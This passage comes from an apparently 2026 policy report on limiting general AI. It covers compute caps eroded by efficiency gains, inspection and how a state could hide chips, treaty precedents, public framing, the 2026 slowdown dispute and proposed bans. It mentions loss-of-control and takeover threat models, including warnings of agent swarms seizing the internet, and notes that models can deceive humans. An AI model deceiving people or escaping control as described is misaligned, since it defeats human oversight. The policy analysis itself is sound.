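Regulators would therefore have to examine combinations of products as well as individual ones, including combinations that customers assemble themselves. The sixth program is the most important to regulate because it chooses the next step. Today a developer would probably use a general model for that job, so rules on general models would cover many of these systems.

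### How cheaper training weakens a computing cap

Better methods and better data let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose a dangerous system would need 100 times as much computing as a fixed cap allows, and that efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year. The system will fit under the cap after

$$t = \frac{\log 100}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

If efficiency triples each year, that takes 4.2 years. If it improves tenfold, it takes two.

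Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The lowest in the table is Epoch AI's calculation from the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

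Without a cap, developers would also use more computing power each year. The table assumes that the largest training runs are at the cap today and would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year.

| Efficiency gain a year | Source of the estimate | Dangerous system possible with a fixed cap | Without a cap | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 5.7 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
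| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | MIRI | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. MIRI measured how quickly later models catch up with a level others have already reached, and followers can learn from a leader's answers. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing. This shortcut would not get anyone past the cap, given how Aguirre counts computing.

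A cap might also slow the efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If gains depend on scale like this, developers who can't build larger models will gain less from better methods. But the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ operations, a billionth of the cap.

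Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found contrary evidence when he examined 36 improvements used in two leading models. Developers could have made half of them with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Both findings may be right, since a small team can invent a method whose full value appears only in a huge model.

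Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but with tenfold gains they would have to cut it to $10^{25}$ operations within two years, which is half of what GPT-4 used. A cap that low would restrict many ordinary products.

### What inspectors could check and what a state could hide

Aguirre is fairly optimistic about enforcement. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* says checking compliance would require cooperation from only a handful of large companies, because so few firms make the necessary chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is more cautious about what inspectors could establish.

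Large data centres are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could find them from satellite images, electricity supplies and sales records, and could count new chips at the few factories that make them. They could also confirm that chips were switched off. It would be harder to check that a working chip runs only approved models and isn't training a new one. Researchers have prototypes for this, but Barnett says the prototypes need to withstand attack by a state.

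A rival state could hide smuggled chips, or refuse to open military sites and secret research programmes. It could also spread training across many small clusters. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Suppose a state hid just 1% as many, or 15,000, and ran them for a year at 40% of their top speed. Using Aguirre's figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second for each chip, they would perform

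$$15{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, about a fifth of the cap. After a single tenfold improvement in efficiency, the same hidden chips could train a model that would need almost twice the cap today.

Finished models are the hardest thing to control. Barnett estimates that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a state has deleted every copy. He therefore wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained. He expects they will also need to restrict AI research, because otherwise a cap on training would become useless. Few researchers can advance the most capable models, so rivals might notice if many of those researchers disappeared into a secret programme,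 though this would help much less once AI could do the research.

### Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and human cloning

Barnett's main precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Nuclear controls have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while subject to inspections, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006.

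Biological weapons are a more worrying comparison. The 1972 convention bans them but has no inspectorate. After signing it, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Much of the equipment can make either vaccines or weapons. Similarly, permitted and forbidden AI models can use the same chips.

Many countries ban reproductive human cloning, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. However, cloning people has little military or commercial value, and early cloning was very unreliable, with Dolly the sheep the only success in 277 attempts. A ban on general AI would have to stop companies and armies from building something they badly want. Norms in biology have also failed to stop a determined individual. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

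Judging by these cases, a treaty could greatly reduce the number of countries building general AI but might not stop them all. Having fewer such countries would help if the danger is misuse or an arms race. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a single country violating the treaty might be enough to cause that.

### Narrow tools can be dangerous too

In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals altered a drug-discovery program to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The program was narrow and did what its users asked, though someone would still have had to make the chemicals. Software that designs proteins could similarly help someone design a toxin. A computing cap would not restrict such programs, since training AlphaFold took a tiny fraction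 of the computing that GPT-4 needed.

Surveillance tools can do harm even when no outsider misuses them. Chinese police have used face recognition to track Uyghurs, with a human operator still in charge. Keeping AI under human control does little to protect people whom those in control want to persecute.

Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, comparing them to a chainsaw and general AI to a pet tiger. He wants strict limits on which powerful systems developers may publish, because users can usually remove the safety measures from a public model. He would also restrict AI that impersonates or manipulates people.

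These dangers show that a rule about generality isn't enough. A ban on general AI might even make some of them worse, if the money and talent that now go into general models went into more powerful biological tools instead. But the dangers aren't a reason to build general AI, which could explain to a novice how to use the same design software.

### Would a leaky limit still be useful?

Aguirre concedes that computing caps will become harder to maintain and may eventually stop mattering, but he argues that they would still give people valuable time. On the table's assumptions, a fixed cap would gain about ten months at Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth, and two and a half years if efficiency only tripled each year. Regulators could gain more time by lowering the cap as methods improved.

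Ten months is a short time to solve alignment, but it could be enough to agree on inspections or finish investigating a serious incident. Barnett adds that the system needed to halt AI development is largely the same as the one needed to slow or steer it. Governments could start tracking chips now without deciding on a ban. Waiting would make tracking harder because there will be more chips in more places, and nobody knows in advance when it will be too late.

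The hardest problem for defenders of a limit is a rival that ignores it. Aguirre answers that a race between the United States and China would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first", because neither country could control it. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will reject this answer and see a one-sided limit as an advantage for the other country. Barnett also thinks a country that restrained itself alone would risk falling behind, so he expects lasting restraint to require that each side can check on the other.

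## How is the rejection of general AI framed in public debate?

Opponents describe general AI as a threat to human life, a theft of people's work, an affront to human dignity, or an untested product from unaccountable companies. Supporters talk about beating China and curing diseases, and often add that nobody can stop the technology. In autumn 2026, most of the public argument was about how fast to build general AI rather than whether to build it, though news reports often treated the two questions as one.

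### How opponents describe general AI

The bluntest framing is that general AI threatens human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares put this in the title of their book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a milder statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Both assume that people could permanently lose control of AI, but only the book rejects the goal of building general AI. Several people who signed the statement run companies that are trying to build it.

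"Theft" covers two complaints. Writers and musicians mean that companies trained models on their work without permission. More than 10,000 of them signed a statement in October 2024 that called this "a major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods. Licences and payment might settle this complaint, since it rests on the premise that training requires consent. Other workers mean that AI will take their jobs, on the assumption that no comparable work will replace them. The truck driver Ron Theusch told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the I-35 motorway. Neither complaint is specific to general AI. A self-driving truck, for example, is a fairly narrow system.

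Religious leaders are the most prominent users of the dignity frame. Pope Leo XIV, for example, fears that AI could turn people into data points. Campaigners call the same worry "dehumanization", which Engagious lists among the present problems it advises them to mention first. The frame assumes that some work and relationships lose their value when a machine replaces a person, however well the machine performs.

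Comparing AI to an untested drug appeals to people who want conditions on AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that drug companies cannot sell new medicines without "rigorous safety checks", and argued that powerful AI should not spread faster than societies can absorb it. The comparison assumes that tests could show a system to be safe, and suggests that a system that passes should be released, as a drug is sold after passing its trials. It therefore doesn't suit people who think no test could ever be good enough.

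People who complain about unaccountable companies assume that the owners are the main problem, or at least that stricter laws would help. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher, said of President Trump's policy, "There is no handling of the issue". Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapprove of how Trump has dealt with AI.

Politicians often combine several frames. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in December 2026 and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He wanted to "control this exploding and dangerous technology".

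### How supporters describe it

Trump prefers to frame AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). This slogan depends on the assumptions that the race has a finish line, that the winner could control what it built, and that China would not agree to slow down. Aguirre denies the second, and nobody has seriously tested the third.

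Others present general AI as inevitable. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that superintelligence was the next stage in the evolution of AI, and described a revolution "already underway". The founders of the AI company Mechanize titled a 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. This frame assumes that no government or treaty could stop development for long. That is hard to reconcile with the race frame, because a supporter who warns that regulation would let China win accepts that political decisions can change who builds the technology and when.

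Supporters' strongest moral claim is that general AI could cure diseases. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called letting people die for lack of AI "a form of murder". He assumes that faster AI development would produce cures soon and that narrow AI tools could not produce the same ones. He also ignores any lives that slower development might save.

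Supporters also label their opponents. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and the word suggests that this expectation comes from a gloomy temperament. Critics of AI companies have used similar language. *Big bang, low bar* recalls a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urging people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Such labels may describe some believers accurately, but they don't show that any premise of the loss-of-control argument is false.

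### Were the Luddites against technology?

"Luddite" is an older insult. In January 2016 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, including Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI the month before.

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Those in Nottinghamshire made stockings on knitting frames, which had been invented in 1589 and which their families had used for generations. They objected to employers who used wide frames to produce cheap, badly made stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and cut pay. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

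In Yorkshire, workers objected more to the machines themselves. Croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames that did the same job but required less skill to use. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled counties. The croppers lost, and their trade disappeared.

The comparison therefore fits some opponents of general AI quite well, though not in the way people usually mean it. Workers who fear that AI will let employers replace them with cheaper, untrained staff have much the same complaint as the stocking-makers. People who want narrow tools but no general AI also resemble the stocking-makers, who accepted some machines and rejected others. The comparison doesn't fit people who mainly fear losing control of AI, since nobody then thought the machines might resist being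 switched off.

People who use "Luddite" as an insult usually assume that history proved the Luddites wrong. Later generations did become much richer, but this didn't help the cloth finishers who never found work as good again.

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the US government to develop the means to pace AI development. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed. On 10 September Trump dismissed fears of extinction.

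Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published a long essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. (Stanciuc's account implies 11 September and Garekar gives 12 September, perhaps because of time zones.) Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes the plan in some detail:

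- Leading companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, access badges and company laptops.
- They would coordinate on safety with help from the United States and other democracies. Stanciuc adds that Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law, which might otherwise forbid rivals to make such agreements.
- Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei admitted that getting cooperation from China would be hard.

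Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, agreed too. Garekar reports support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and signs of agreement from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

When reporters asked Trump about the idea on 13 September, he said that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. With the audience listening, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Huang also considers the risks overblown.

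Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the other company heads. ABC News reports that by 16 September he had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, who had by then left his post, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He also said the companies' motives for slowing down were not purely altruistic, because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

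These two criticisms conflict, because the same rules can hardly bankrupt the leading companies and also protect them from competition. Sacks's criticism is more plausible, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But a self-interested warning can still be true. Trump's administration had itself taken one AI danger seriously enough to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June, because it feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

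### Slowing down and giving up the goal

None of the company heads who backed Amodei proposed abandoning general AI. Altman said progress would continue to be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". The table compares their positions with those of people who reject the goal, at least for now.

| Who | Pace of development | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | No slowdown | The United States should get there first |
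| Zuckerberg | No coordinated slowdown | Build it for everyone |
| Altman | Slower than it could be | Build it, with limits and safeguards |
| Amodei | Slow down jointly, with outside evaluators | No call to abandon it |
| Sanders | Pause advanced AI | Ban it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Halt worldwide | Do not build it with anything like present methods |

News reports often don't distinguish clearly between slowing AI development and stopping it. ABC News wrote of suggestions to "hit the brakes" on AI, which could mean anything from slowing slightly to stopping completely, although the same article quotes Altman explaining that pacing does not mean stopping. Trump went further, responding to a proposal for slower development as if it would destroy the industry.

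Campaigners for a ban can use the confusion to make Altman and Amodei sound like allies, and opponents of any regulation can use it to make a request for outside evaluators sound like a ban. The public seems able to tell the positions apart when pollsters list them. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found in June that a majority of likely voters preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to either a ban or no rules at all.

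### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also promised to encourage the technology instead of restraining it, and rejected global control (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later, after a White House summit with technology executives, he signed an order making the new name official, and the executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

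The White House's 29 September order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. According to the order, as quoted by Giella, today's systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and the new term better captures their "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities".

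But the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, which would include a spam filter. The usual sense of superintelligence, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is far narrower. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the draft was due on 28 November.

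The change makes it harder for opponents of superintelligence to call for a ban. A law banning "Super Intelligence" as the order defines it would also ban AlphaFold and most software that recommends films. A politician could also truthfully say that Americans already use Super Intelligence every day, which might make a ban on superintelligence sound absurd.

Some of the criticism concerns the policy behind the name. Stan cites the technology writer Lance Ulanoff, who thinks Trump's real message was that he does not want the technology regulated. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models that have reached, or are close to, superintelligence in the usual sense.

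On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* that the order binds only federal agencies. Some executives adopted the new name willingly. Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos told Fox News that "artificial" was "not a very flattering thing" to call the technology.

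Federal agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found that by early December a State Department page described one programme as its main effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. On 4 December, Trump sounded slightly less sure about the word: "Sometimes it might be too super. We have to be a little bit careful ..."

No pollster appears to have tested whether the new name changes opinions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but that result measures opinion of the systems rather than the effect of the name. The name could raise or lower support. Bezos may be right that "super" flatters the technology, but the Bryson Gillette survey found more resistance to "superhuman" AI than to AI that equals experts. A pollster could test this by randomly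 varying the name in an otherwise identical question.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the extinction frame say it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

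The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how much they would matter.

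Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The effect was modest: an increase of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range.

Reading about catastrophe did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where those who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement, found no such drop.

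The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. If none of the effects were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about

$$69 \times 0.05 \approx 3.5$$

apparent findings by chance. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, and after the correction the 0.42-point drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Their conclusion that headlines about extinction do not generally distract readers seems right. In all four groups of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

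The experiments provide less evidence about institutions, which have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if readers can worry about two things at once, talk of extinction could still affect what governments regulate and which research gets funded. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

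*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts another version of the argument, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so crowds out present problems. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

Even Hoes, one of the researchers who tested the distraction claim, dismissively contrasted present threats with "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results online. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to that phrase but accepts the finding, and adds that any bias the phrase revealed would have worked against the result.

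### Which messages persuade people?

A frame can be harmless to other causes and still fail to persuade anyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI risk on six themes. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four messages at random. The person chose the most and the least compelling, so each message appeared to each person about three times:

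$$\frac{15 \times 4}{18} \approx 3.3$$

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, but appealed more to the oldest people and Trump voters. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second to last in most groups, though fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

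Because this method forces people to choose, it measures only relative appeal. A message could come last and still move many people. Someone who says a message would make them sign a petition may also never sign one. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who worried about jobs rarely saw the issue as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the highest-scoring theme may not produce the most political action.

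Most of the researchers work for organisations that want stronger rules on AI, but that gives them little reason to make extinction look like a weak argument, since they consider the danger real. They suggest the argument is weak because people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to an event with no precedent. They ran the test before the security incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract. Even so, the Engagious tests of July and August 2026 had similar results.

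A longer text can change some views quickly. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans before and after they read several pages of text. The study ran from January to May 2026, and the researchers analysed 815 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. One group of 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

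The result for society is more reliable than the one for safety testing, because people answered the same question about society in both rounds. The questions about safety testing changed, which may explain some of the shift in those answers. The articles did not clearly change people's views on whether humans would lose control of AI. A frightening text may therefore lower people's general opinion of AI without convincing them of its main argument.

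The other four groups read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of the texts used humanlike language, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other half described "the mechanisms behind them". The choice of language made little or no difference to people's views. The content of a message seems to matter more than whether it uses humanlike language. Hou and colleagues caution, though, that years of such language could have an effect that one reading does not.

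People who choose to hear the full argument that AI could cause human extinction often accept it. In March 2026, researchers surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event that included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate afterwards of a 70% chance of extinction or severe loss of human power if AI development went unimpeded. But people who attend a talk on a book with that title are likely to be worried already, so the figure is weak evidence of how the same arguments would affect the public.

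### How news media cover AI

Most people encounter these frames in the news. A study of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, summarised in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), found that early coverage was mainly about business and technology. The paper also summarises research on 30 years of the *New York Times*, which found that its articles on AI were generally optimistic. Worries about loss of control and jobs grew over time. Another study found that journalists rarely included the views of ordinary citizens.

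More recent North American coverage is unusually cautious. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the morals of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of North American stories were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress and cooperation, than those of stories from the other regions.

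This does not mean that North American journalists are especially hostile to AI. Piper and Pearman compared these stories with 4,000 others that were not mainly about AI. In North America, about 33% of the AI stories were negative, compared with 41% of the others. North American articles contained cautionary lessons about AI 15 percentage points more often than articles elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers accounted for how negative each article was. General negativity may therefore explain about two thirds of the difference. That could be an overestimate, because describing the dangers of AI itself makes a story more negative.

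Piper and Pearman did not separate general AI from chatbots and other products, so their figures cannot show whether journalists are harsher about general AI than about those products. They found that in North American coverage, stories linking AI to politics were the most negative, followed by those about media, entertainment and law. Stories about health care were generally more positive.

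## Has public opposition changed what companies and governments do?

Public opposition has made data centres harder to build in dozens of American communities, but it has not stopped any leading company from trying to build general AI. A few states have passed safety rules for the most capable models, though none forbids building them. A bill in Congress to ban superintelligence had very little chance of passing in 2026.

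### Who organises against general AI?

| Group | Demand | Main methods | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters, polls, media campaigns | More than 35 full-time staff |
| ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence | Meetings with lawmakers | More than 100 British parliamentarians backed its campaign by December 2025 |
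| Stop AI | Ban general AI and superintelligence permanently | Blockades and other civil disobedience | A small group around San Francisco |
| PauseAI | Pause training of the most powerful systems until they are safe | Lawful protests, letters to lawmakers | Volunteers in several countries |
| AFL-CIO, the main US union federation | Protect workers and give them a say | Bargaining, strikes, lobbying | About 15 million members |
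| Christian leaders | No single demand | Teaching, open letters | Churches with many millions of members |

PauseAI and Stop AI differ in aims and tactics. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty and keeps its protests legal. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. Of the three groups, London-based ControlAI comes closest to making the case for narrow tools. It asks British politicians to support a statement praising specialised AI for science and medicine and calling superintelligence a threat to security.

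Religious leaders are divided too. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical who advised Trump, calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, objects more mildly to racing ahead without clear moral limits.

Unions have asked for less than the other groups and have won more from companies. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days, and the studios agreed not to make writers use AI and not to treat its output as a writer's work. The strike worked because studios needed writers. General AI could remove that bargaining power, but few unions have demanded a halt to its development.

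### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known appeal against building superintelligence is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

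The open letter's signatories rarely agree on anything else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. According to the Future of Life Institute, some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The letter had more than 50,000 signatures within weeks, and the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 by June 2026.

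The statement is worded loosely enough for people with different aims to sign it. The actor Stephen Fry rejects the goal of superintelligence, saying there is "simply no need" to pursue it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement also leaves companies free to build general AI that matches human abilities without exceeding them.

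Critics object that nobody could apply the two conditions. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the statement too vague to turn into policy. He also pointed out that proving superintelligence safe might require some authorised body to build it first. That is a serious problem for a permanent ban but less so for a temporary one, because researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems before anyone has to decide.

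The institute's president, Max Tegmark, weakened the case by claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% is everyone in the Bryson Gillette poll who did not choose development "as quickly as possible", including people who were content with normal business development and people with no clear view.

The appeal for a superintelligence ban did not change the companies' plans. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted at the time that they were still racing to build superintelligence, and that Trump's science adviser had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk. (The Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) The institute's earlier letter, in March 2023, gathered more than 30,000 signatures for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused.

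### The bill behind the 68%

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill goes further than the Statement because its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

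The reported 68% support for slowing AI comes from a Data for Progress poll that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders/Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 25% opposed the bill, and that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it.

The figure is poor evidence of support for banning general AI. Common Dreams describes the ban as covering programs that surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That definition includes what most people call general AI, and perhaps some models already on sale.

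The poll also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose in June, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's. But when the only alternative was no regulation, voters preferred a temporary ban by 63% to 17%. Many of the 68% probably wanted strict rules of some kind and would have accepted something milder.

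The bill has divided people who worry about superintelligence. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans. Today's models already have that ability, so a strict reading might outlaw much of the industry.

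Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on even modest AI rules. Common Dreams reports that a rival bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but bills not passed by early January expire with the old Congress, and Trump could veto a new version.

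### State laws and other countries

States have done more. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Massachusetts senators debated a commission on AI safety in July, and GBH (2026) reports that three quarters of the state's voters supported the proposed rules.

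These laws regulate how companies build advanced AI but do not stop them from building it. Even so, the industry has tried to override them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote was in line with public opinion. In an AI Policy Institute poll a year later, only 16% of voters said they would bar states from regulating AI.

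Britain, like America, has a gap between promises and law. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, even though some parliamentarians backed ControlAI.

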